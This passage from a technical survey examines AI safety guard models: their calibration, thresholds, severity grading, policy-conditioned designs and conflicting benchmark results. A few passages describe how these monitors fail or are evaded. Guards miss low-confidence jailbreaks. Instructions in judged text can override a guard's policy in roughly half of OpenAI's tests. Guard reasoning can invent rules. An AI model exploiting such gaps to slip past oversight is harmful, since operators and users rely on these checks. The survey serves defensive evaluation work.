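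On jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 on prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. With that F1, at most 13.4% of its verdicts can be wrong, so overconfident mistakes can account for less than half of the ECE. WildGuard must also have flagged many attacks correctly but with low confidence. An operator who blocks only above a high confidence threshold would miss those attacks.

Temperature scaling helped most with a *T* chosen on examples similar to the test data. On WildGuard's test prompts, a *T* chosen on XSTest lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE only from 20.5% to 20.4%, while one chosen on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data lowered it to 16.4%. The remaining error is partly a bias towards "safe", since Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the unsafe prompts and flagged only 4.4% of the safe ones. Temperature scaling can't correct this bias because it never moves a score across 0.5. The developer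 would also have to add a constant to the difference between the logits.

For prompts, the team recommends another method, *contextual calibration*, which needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard a meaningless input, such as a single space, and divides all later probabilities by the guard's probabilities for that input. The method lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, but for only two when datasets containing only unsafe prompts are excluded. It failed badly on WildGuard, which gives a space a 99.5% probability of being safe. Dividing by that output multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every text, and WildGuard's ECE on OpenAI's data rose to 58.7%.

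#### Later measurements

More recent guards have lower errors, mostly in tests by their own developers. Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 8.8% for their LLaDA-Guard and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some of a text's words and computes how well it can restore them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score comes from the difference between the two results.

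Results on ToxicChat show why calibration matters at a fixed threshold. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 89.8 against 84.5. But at a threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 68.9, while LLaDA-Guard's was 77.6. Tuning Qwen3Guard's threshold could probably reverse the F1 result.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training existing Llama Guard models to give consistent verdicts when only the wording changes cut their ECE by 35% to 40% on one set of responses. These results come from different test sets, so they don't show how much guards have improved overall.

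### Reasoning and low false positive rates

When unsafe text is rare, the operator needs a very high threshold, so the guard has to distinguish between texts that all score close to 1. Chegini and colleagues found that guards do this worse when they write out their reasoning first.

The researchers tested nine models on nine sets of prompts and responses, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. In both cases, the score came from the probabilities of the answers "Safe" and "Unsafe". They measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, then raised the threshold until the model flagged no more than 1% of safe texts and measured recall at that threshold. The table shows results for five of the models, in percent. Only the first model in the table had further training as a guard.

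| Model | Accuracy, with reasoning | Accuracy, without | Recall at 1% false positives, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion), trained as a guard | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 81.9 | 79.4 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| QwQ (32 billion) | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| K2-Think | 82.4 | 81.7 | 16.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32 billion) | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |

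Reasoning raised accuracy in seven of the nine models, sometimes only slightly, but lowered recall at the 1% limit in all nine. At a 5% limit, the trained guard still had lower recall with reasoning (46.0%) than without it (62.6%).

The team attributes this to reasoning, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1 even when the verdict is wrong. They stopped the reasoning after each token and read the score. For one safe prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned towards the wrong answer. A wrong flag like this scores as high as a correct one, so no threshold can separate them.

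Recall at a 1% false-alarm limit is unstable on small test sets. The Aegis test set has only 126 safe prompts, so the limit allows one false alarm, and a single mislabelled prompt could change the result greatly. The averages over nine test sets are more reliable, and all nine models moved in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Na found the same pattern in a guard for text and images that reasons before its verdict. The guard had 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate. Some of that loss may come from rounding, since a computer can store two different very high probabilities as exactly 1. If so, an operator could recover some of it by comparing logits instead.

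Asking the model to state its confidence as a number doesn't solve the problem. In a separate test of QwQ without reasoning, recall at the 1% limit was 30.6% with scores from token probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence. With reasoning, it was 16.8% and 15.5%. Chegini and colleagues suspect that stated numbers are too coarse for fine adjustments. FlexGuard could have the same weakness, since it writes its reasons and then a score from 0 to 100.

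The team's preferred remedy is to average the scores with and without reasoning. They claim this keeps the strengths of both, but the evidence for safety is mixed. They report results for averaging on five models. On recall at the 1% limit, it beat both methods in three models, by at most 1.3 points, and did worse than scoring without reasoning in the other two. It also takes as long as reasoning alone.

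### What a grade adds to a score

The threshold formula uses the same penalty for every miss, but missing an insult is much less serious than missing instructions for making toxic gas. If the guard also grades severity, the operator can set a different penalty for each level. Suppose two responses each have a 0.6 chance of being unsafe, and the penalty for a false block is 1.

| | Lowest level | Highest level |
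|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | 0.5 | 20 |
| Expected cost of passing | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |
| Expected cost of blocking | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Threshold | 0.67 | 0.05 |

The operator should pass the first response and block the second. No threshold on the score alone can do this, because both responses have the same score.

How much grades reduce the expected loss depends on the score. Suppose that at each score, half of the responses would be at the lowest level if unsafe, and half at the highest. Without grades, the average loss from a miss is 10.25 and the best threshold is 0.09. The table compares the expected loss per response.

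| Chance of being unsafe | Score alone | Score and grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The grade doesn't help when the score is below 0.05 or above 0.67, because the decision is the same for both levels. Between those scores, it can help a lot. At 0.20, an operator with only the score would block every response, including mild ones that are probably safe.

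The guard may also be unsure of the level. Suppose it gives a response a probability of 0.4 for safe, 0.5 for the lowest level and 0.1 for the highest. Passing the response has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.25, compared with 0.4 for blocking it, so the 0.1 probability of the highest level is enough to justify blocking. If the guard wrote only the most probable level as text, the operator would treat the response as mild and pass it. The operator therefore needs the probability of every level.

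### When one score is enough

An operator who only wants to be stricter or more lenient doesn't need grades. With one calibrated guard, a children's tutor could block everything scored above 0.1 and a research tool everything scored above 0.7. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes offer a similar choice but only two settings. An operator can also set a threshold for each harm category, which partly accounts for how serious different mistakes are, since a miss on chemical weapons is nearly always more serious than a miss on profanity.

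The score may also partly reflect severity. BingoGuard's score separates mild harm from serious harm fairly well, but not serious harm from extreme harm. Where more severe content already gets higher scores, adding a grade changes fewer decisions.

The strongest reason to prefer a single score is that grades can be wrong. In the example with a 0.6 chance of being unsafe, passing the mild response lowers the expected loss by only 0.1. Suppose a share *e* of the unsafe responses that the guard grades as lowest are really at the highest level. The average loss from a miss among them is then 0.5 + 19.5*e*, and passing is no longer better than blocking once *e* exceeds 0.9%. At a score of 0.2, passing remains better until *e* reaches about 18%. So an operator should pass a probably unsafe response because of a low grade only if the guard almost never mistakes extreme harm for mild harm, and overall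 accuracy on severity levels doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Options besides blocking

An operator can also send a text to a human reviewer. Suppose a review has a cost of 0.2 and the reviewer is always right. For a response at the lowest level, with a miss cost of 0.5, review has the lowest expected cost for scores between 0.4 and 0.8. At the highest level, with a miss cost of 20, that range widens to between 0.01 and 0.8. The grade therefore greatly affects which texts reviewers should see. Real reviewers make mistakes and disagree, as the studies of clinicians found. A chatbot user also may not wait for a review, so review suits reports, account bans and audits better than live conversation.

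Na found that when ResponseGuard referred the least confident half of its cases for further review, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Half of all traffic is far too much for people to review, so most of the referred cases would have to go to a slower model. Low confidence is also not the best criterion for referral when one kind of error is worse than the other. If allowing unsafe text is 9 times as bad as blocking safe text, the best automatic decision has its highest expected loss at a score of 0.1, where the guard is 90% confident that the text is safe.

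A model that reasons before its verdict could serve as the slower second check. Chegini and colleagues found that one Llama model flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered without reasoning, and cleared 705 of them when it reasoned first. But reasoning also lowered that model's accuracy from 80.0% to 77.7%, so if both results come from the same runs, it must also have cleared many unsafe texts.

Referral only works if the guard's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a training loss designed to achieve this, which compares the guard's confidence in a verdict with the probability it assigns to the correct label when the same case appears in other formats. The loss penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, because a person can still review a case the guard is unsure about. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a second model to estimate whether a guard's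 verdict is right, which could help operators whose guard returns no score. On 13 datasets kept out of training, the second model was good at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones, even when a strong guard left little room to improve accuracy.

The main model can also give a cautious answer, which doesn't make the user wait for a reviewer. If someone asks about mixing household cleaners, it could explain which products to keep apart and leave out the amounts and conditions that produce gas. Suppose this less complete answer causes a loss of 0.3 when the user's purpose is innocent and removes nine tenths of the harm when it isn't. For a prompt with a score of 0.1 at the highest level, the expected loss is 2 for passing it, 0.9 for blocking it and 0.47 for a cautious answer. For a prompt with the same score at the lowest level, the expected loss from passing it is only 0.05, so the operator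 should let the main model answer normally.

These figures depend on how much harm a cautious answer prevents, which the operator would have to test. The main model also needs an indication of what to be cautious about, and the harm category is more useful for this than the severity level. For example, a reply to someone who mentions self-harm should point to crisis services, while a reply about cleaning products should warn about fumes.

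## What happens when the safety policy changes?

An operator can make a guard stricter or more lenient overall by moving its threshold, but a new policy may be stricter about some content and more lenient about other content. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health company whose new policy allows general wellness advice but forbids diagnostic prescriptions. A guard trained to flag all medical advice might give both a score of 0.9. No threshold could then separate them, and every training example of wellness advice is now wrongly labelled unsafe.

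When the safety policy changes, developers usually relabel the data and retrain the guard. This is slow because, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, an ordinary classifier never receives the policy and has to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples.

The alternative is to put the policy in the guard's input, next to the text. The label is still binary, but it now indicates whether the text breaks that particular policy, so the same text can be a "yes" under one policy and a "no" under another without contradiction. Llama Guard's editable list of categories was an early version of this idea, and newer guards accept rules in the operator's own words.

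### Shieldstral: the policy as a question

Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters and accepts text and images, takes an input with three parts:

- The *instruction* describes the task and how strict to be.
- The *query* is a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?"
- The *document* is the content to judge, which can be a prompt, a response, both together or an image.

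The model answers with one token, and the software computes a score from the logits of "yes" and "no", as with ShieldGemma. For the detailed answer about household cleaners, an operator could ask "Does this response explain how to make a toxic gas?" and should get a "yes". The question "Does this response encourage suicide?" should get a "no" for the same text.

Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* calls the score calibrated. The technical report, *Shieldstral*, gives F1 at a threshold of 0.5 but no measure of calibration, so an operator should check the calibration before treating the scores as probabilities.

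#### Combining datasets that disagree

Mistral trained the guard on about 54.1 million examples. Of these, 45.2 million came from public text datasets, 4.4 million were written by a language model, and 4.5 million include images. These figures overstate the variety of the data, because the same text can appear many times with different questions and wording.

The public datasets follow different policies and use different kinds of labels. Mistral wrote a separate conversion procedure for each dataset, which turns its labels into yes-or-no questions and adds an instruction of suitable strictness. Jailbreak data gets a strict instruction to flag borderline cases, general safety and hate speech data get a moderate one, and data about response quality gets a lenient one. A language model then filtered out doubtful labels.

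However, strictness is correlated with the type of text in this data, so the model could learn to associate "strict" with jailbreaks rather than with a lower threshold for flagging any text. No experiment in *Shieldstral* changes only the strictness for a given text. An operator who wants to control the guard by changing the strictness should first test whether that works.

#### Matching and non-matching questions

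Mistral paired each harmful text with questions about categories it fits and categories it doesn't. One text in the training data encourages someone to set fire to a building while people sleep inside. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a related category that the text doesn't fit. A model that had only learned to recognize harmful text would answer "yes" to both questions.

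The non-matching questions name either a category absent from the text or a group of people that the text doesn't target. Mistral also paired safe texts with general questions about harm.

Public datasets rarely distinguish between similar kinds of harm, so Mistral had a language model write examples that do. The model received a safe text and two similar categories from a list of 73. It rewrote the text to violate one category but not the other, and wrote a question about each category. The categories belong to broader groups, so the rewritten text also provided a "yes" example for every broader group that contains the violated category.

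These labels depend on the language model following its instructions. If it writes a text that fits both categories, the "no" label is wrong.

#### Results on public tests

Shieldstral has an average F1 of 84.9 on the public text tests. This matches gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an OpenAI guard that is nearly seven times as large and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Although the averages are equal, there are large differences between languages. The table gives F1 on prompts from two multilingual test sets, RTP-LX and PolyGuard.

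| Language | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4 | 87.7 |
| Spanish | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Arabic | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| Indonesian | 55.5 | 78.5 |

On responses, the two guards are within 2 points of each other in every language listed.

Shieldstral may also have an advantage on public tests because it was trained on public datasets. Mistral kept the test items out of training, but a model could still learn from other items in the same collections how their designers separate safe from unsafe content. gpt-oss-safeguard has to infer this from the policy text it receives.

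#### Who labelled the test of new policies

Mistral built a separate test of whether the guard can apply policies it was not trained on. The test has 52 narrow categories in 12 broad groups. People wrote its 90 questions, one for each category and each group at every level. For each question, a language model wrote pairs of texts, one that matches the question and one that fits a neighbouring category. Another language model checked the labels, and Mistral discarded the texts that failed. Neither model was used to produce the training data.

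*Shieldstral* reports no human labelling of the texts. The ground truth is therefore the category that one language model was told to write about and a second model confirmed. On this test, Shieldstral has an F1 of 91.3 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B has 94.1.

Both scores probably overstate how well the guards would apply an operator's policy. The check by a second model tends to remove borderline texts, which are the hardest to judge. Some of the remaining labels are also debatable. For example, a text about kidnapping is labelled "no" for whether it describes deliberate physical harm, but a human annotator might well disagree, depending on how the kidnapper treats the victim.

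The policies are not very new either, because 10 of the 12 broad groups have a loose counterpart in the training data, though with different names and boundaries. Each policy is also a single question, without the definitions and exceptions of a real policy document.

The comparison with fixed-category guards is even less informative. Both texts in a pair are harmful, so a good fixed-category guard should flag both. If half of the texts match the question, that guard gets a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of only 67%, even though it labelled every text correctly under its own categories.

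A comparison of training stages shows how much the generated examples contributed. The same language models wrote both the training data and the validation set used in this comparison.

| Version of Shieldstral | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on public data | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Trained on public and generated data | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Final blend | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

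*Shieldstral* presents the F1 of 61.1 as a sign that public data alone lets the guard handle unfamiliar policies. But about 62% of the validation items are "yes" cases, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 76.7. The high precision is better evidence, because the model's "yes" answers were usually right, though it gave too few of them.

Adding the generated data caused the opposite problem. The model found nearly all the matches but also output "yes" for about half of the non-matching texts. Mistral reduced this to about one in eight by blending the weights of three models: 60% from this version, 30% from the version trained on public data, and 10% from a general chat model.

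### gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Anyone can download and run the models. The operator supplies a policy of any length along with the text to be judged, and the model writes out its reasoning, then its conclusion. OpenAI suggests uses far from the usual harm categories, such as finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum or fake reviews on a review site.

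The method comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. So supplying the policy as text does not remove the need for expert labels. The model learns from those labels how to apply rules in general, and an operator who writes a new policy still needs some expert labels to check that the model applies it as intended.

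OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests the models in two ways. In the internal test, the model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as right only if it matched the reference label for every policy. The other test measured F1 on two public datasets.

| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
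| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, without guard training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B, without guard training | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The 46.3% is how often the model got every policy right at once, so its accuracy on each policy can be much higher. If there were ten policies and the model's mistakes on them were independent, 92.6% accuracy on each would mean getting all ten right about 46% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't work out the accuracy on a single policy from this result.

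Training as a guard raised scores by 11 to 14 points on the internal test, but by only 2.5 to 4.2 points on the public datasets. This difference makes sense if the training mainly taught the models to follow a particular policy closely. A guard with fixed rules can do as well on the public datasets. In loose mode, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 81.3 on OpenAI's moderation data and 82.8 on ToxicChat, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

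OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning from the policy, and that this reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computation. OpenAI therefore runs small classifiers first and uses Safety Reasoner only on the content they select. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computation in some recent launches.

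The written reasoning is useful for finding unclear rules, but it is not a reliable record of how the model applied the policy. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy.

When the policy is part of the input, attackers may also be able to override it by putting instructions in the text being judged. In one test, OpenAI checked whether a user message could make the model write a phrase that its system message forbade. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51% of these attempts, compared with 64% for the same model without guard training. The test used the model as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against, so the rate could differ in moderation. The result is still a good reason to test a guard on texts written to change its policy.

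### Longer policies

A real policy may have dozens of rules, some of which are exceptions to others. One rule might forbid instructions for making dangerous gases, while another allows them in training material for chemists. A guard then has to find the rules that apply and work out which takes priority.

*SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five guards on policies of this kind and found them "far from reliable". Both had particular trouble with rules that depend on one another and with policies that define new concepts. Checking each rule separately improved the results but multiplies the work.

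The training data in *AdaGuard* covers policies with 1 to 100 rules. It includes pairs of examples in which only the policy or only the behaviour changes, and each example lists every rule the behaviour breaks. The resulting 4-billion-parameter guard was right on 89.3% of its developers' own test but 71.8% of DynaBench, a test from outside the project. The drop suggests that the guard's skill carries over only partly to policies and texts that other people wrote.

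Long policies also make the guard slower if it reasons about them in writing. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, trained a guard to reason in ten internal steps and write only the verdict and the rules that the text breaks. It averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times as fast as a model of the same size that reasons in writing.

### CourtGuard and PolicyLM

CourtGuard gets its verdicts from a debate between copies of an ordinary language model. It first searches the policy documents for the passages closest to the response being judged. One copy then argues that the response is dangerous and another defends it, normally for two rounds. A third copy, the judge, gives the response two scores from 1 to 3, one for breaking the policy and one for practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 means "safe", 4 means "borderline", and 5 or 6 means "unsafe".

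The operator changes CourtGuard's policy by replacing its documents. Suleymanov and colleagues swapped in rules about vandalism on Wikipedia and tested CourtGuard on 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90% correctly. This is good evidence that the method can handle an unfamiliar task, although with only 100 edits its true accuracy could be several points higher or lower.

On eight safety datasets, CourtGuard had an average F1 of 0.86 with gpt-oss-20B as its underlying model. The same model reasoning alone averaged 0.82, and WildGuard averaged 0.84. CourtGuard needs five model calls for each response, four for the debate and one for the judge. If the operator's policy never changes, that is a lot of computation for a small lead over WildGuard.

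PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, is designed for speed. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) describe a 1.7-billion-parameter version that reads the operator's policy and scores each of its categories in a single pass. They say it is fast enough for live chat, but give no accuracy figures. The article marks the model's release through ROOST, a non-profit for open safety tools, which wrote the accompanying guide with Musubi.

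According to Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, a page from a company that hosts the model, an earlier version of the guard with 1 billion parameters bases its verdict mostly on the text being checked rather than on the policy's individual clauses. This is a serious weakness, because an operator who edits one rule can't rely on the verdict to change. The page doesn't cover the 1.7-billion-parameter version, so operators would need to check whether it has the same weakness.

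The earlier version's scores also depend on where the policy comes from. The recommended threshold is 0.46 for its built-in categories but 0.115 for an operator's own policy, because the scores are lower there. Operators can therefore change the rules, but the same score may not mean the same thing under a different policy.

### Two very different scores for ShieldGemma

Operators choosing between these guards depend on published comparisons, which can report very different scores for the same model. Yin and colleagues give ShieldGemma an F1 of 88.1 on WildGuard's test prompts, while the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives it 54.2. ShieldGemma would be level with the best guards on the first score but last by a wide margin on the second.

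Model size is an unlikely cause. Yin and colleagues label the ShieldGemma model they tested "7B", while the Qwen team tested versions with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. ShieldGemma's text models come in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion, so "7B" is probably a mistake for 9 billion. Size also made almost no difference in the Qwen team's tests, where the two versions scored 54.2 and 54.3.

A misprint is also unlikely. On the BingoGuard test, ShieldGemma caught more harmful responses than WildGuard, but in the Qwen team's results on responses it was far behind WildGuard, with an average F1 of 62.2 against 79.9. The two teams evidently ran ShieldGemma differently, making it much more likely to flag a text in one team's tests than in the other's.

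The wording of the policy is a plausible cause. ShieldGemma judges a text against a guideline that the tester supplies, and Google advertises it for only four kinds of harm. A tester who checks each prompt against several guidelines and keeps the highest score will catch more unsafe prompts than one who uses a single narrow guideline, which misses other kinds of harm. The Qwen team's results are consistent with the use of a single narrow guideline. ShieldGemma's F1 on HarmBench was 60.6, which means it flagged only about 43% of the prompts, since all of them are harmful.

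*Shieldstral* provides some support for this explanation. Mistral's tests all used a threshold of 0.5. ShieldGemma had an F1 of 52.0 on English prompts from the two multilingual sets, but on the test of new policies, where each text came with a specific question, it scored above 85 on most of the 12 broad groups. For cybercrime it scored 97.2, above Shieldstral's 95.4. The tests use different texts, so the wording of the questions may not explain the whole gap, but ShieldGemma can do well when the question suits the text.

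The two teams may also have used different thresholds. Without both teams' exact guidelines and thresholds, nobody can tell which of these causes produced the gap. Rerunning the same model with several guidelines and every threshold would show which did.

There is a similar conflict on ToxicChat, where OpenAI reports an F1 of 79.9 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B and Suleymanov and colleagues report 32 (0.32 on their scale). The scores probably differ because Suleymanov and colleagues tested the guards as judges of responses, while ToxicChat's labels apply to what the user wrote. Both scores could be correct, but only OpenAI's measures the task that the labels describe.

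### The Artificial Analysis comparison

A single tester who runs every guard under the same conditions avoids some of these problems. Artificial Analysis tested 15 models this way on 7,232 prompts: 1,699 from WildGuard's test set, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. It scored only prompts, not responses.

The models received their policies in different ways. Six, including Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, used their own built-in format. Three, including WildGuard, used a template from their developer. Four that accept a policy, including gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma, received a broad one that Artificial Analysis wrote. Two general models without guard training received a short instruction.

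Artificial Analysis kept each policy the same for all three datasets. This is fair in that no guard got a hint about the test, but it removes the main advantage of guards that accept a policy. The line between safe and unsafe differs between WildGuard and ToxicChat, and an operator could describe either line in a sentence or two. The guideline for ShieldGemma also covered more than the four kinds of harm that Google advertises, which Artificial Analysis acknowledges made the model's task broader.

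The headline average gives the three datasets equal weight, so each XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. This favours guards that are good at recognizing XSTest's harmless questions that contain alarming words.

Artificial Analysis plots the individual scores and draws mostly qualitative conclusions. It doesn't name a best guard, because which mistakes and how much delay are acceptable varies by product. It measured speed by timing each model on the same 450 prompts, one at a time. All but one ran on similar chips, and OpenAI's moderation service ran over the internet, so its time is not directly comparable.

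NVIDIA was a partner in this comparison and made four of the 15 models. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published every prompt and policy it used so others can repeat the tests. The partnership could still have influenced choices made before testing, such as which datasets to include and whether to test responses. A comparison by someone with no connection to a developer would be stronger evidence, particularly if NVIDIA's models lead by only a point or two.

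### Forcing graded verdicts into binary tests

All these comparisons use only two labels, safe and unsafe, so testers have to decide how to count a guard's middle labels. Published papers have counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label in at least three ways. The Qwen team counted it as safe or unsafe depending on which gave the better score on each test set. Abdelnasser and colleagues, who tested Arabic models, counted it as unsafe in their main analyses. Mistral calculated F1 both ways and reported the average.

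The choice can change a guard's rank. The table applies the rules to the Qwen team's own F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter guard.

| Treatment of "controversial" | ToxicChat | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 68.9 | 91.4 |
| Safe | 82.8 | 76.0 |
| Average of the two scores | 75.9 | 83.7 |
| Better of the two scores | 82.8 | 91.4 |

On Aegis, Qwen3Guard scores above WildGuard's 89.4 if controversial prompts count as unsafe, and well below it if the scores from its two modes are averaged. The average is a cautious summary when the tester doesn't know which mode an operator would choose. But no operator would get that score, because a deployed guard has to run in one mode or the other.

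Artificial Analysis converted every answer to safe or unsafe but doesn't specify how it counted "controversial". In the Qwen team's results, counting "controversial" as safe instead of unsafe raises F1 by 13.9 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 3.3 on WildGuard's prompts. Together these changes would raise the average over those two datasets and XSTest by about 3.5 points, ignoring any change on XSTest. That could easily exceed the gap between guards ranked next to each other.

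A template can also turn a middle label into a harm category before any test begins. Aegis introduced "needs caution" as a middle label, but the NVIDIA templates that Artificial Analysis used list it alongside violence and malware. One template places it under the heading of unsafe content. A guard that follows this template literally would report an ambiguous prompt as unsafe and give ambiguity as the reason.

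Binary scores also hide how well a guard uses its middle label. Suppose two guards judge 100 unsafe texts and 900 safe ones, with these results:

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts labelled unsafe / controversial / safe | 70 / 20 / 10 | 30 / 60 / 10 |
| Safe texts labelled unsafe / controversial / safe | 10 / 40 / 850 | 40 / 10 / 850 |
| F1 if controversial counts as unsafe | 0.75 | 0.75 |
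| F1 if controversial counts as safe | 0.78 | 0.35 |

If the tester counts controversial texts as unsafe, the guards score the same, since each catches 90 unsafe texts and flags 50 safe ones. But Guard A's "unsafe" label is right seven times out of eight, while Guard B's is wrong more than half the time. Guard A would be far more useful to an operator who blocks unsafe texts and sends controversial ones to a reviewer.

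Reporting both F1 scores reveals this difference, but it doesn't show whether the controversial label is correct. Suppose a text is acceptable in a research tool but forbidden in a children's app. The correct label is "controversial", but a binary test set labels every text either safe or unsafe. The guard then gets no credit for recognizing that policies differ, and its score depends on which policy the test's designers chose.

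A test can measure how a guard responds to a policy change only if it labels each item under several policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for 265 images, with an average of 7.55 policies per image, and found that existing guards often failed to change their verdict when the policy changed. A text version could check whether the items a guard calls controversial are the ones that some policies allow and others forbid. It could also check whether a guard that reads the policy gives the right binary verdict under each one.
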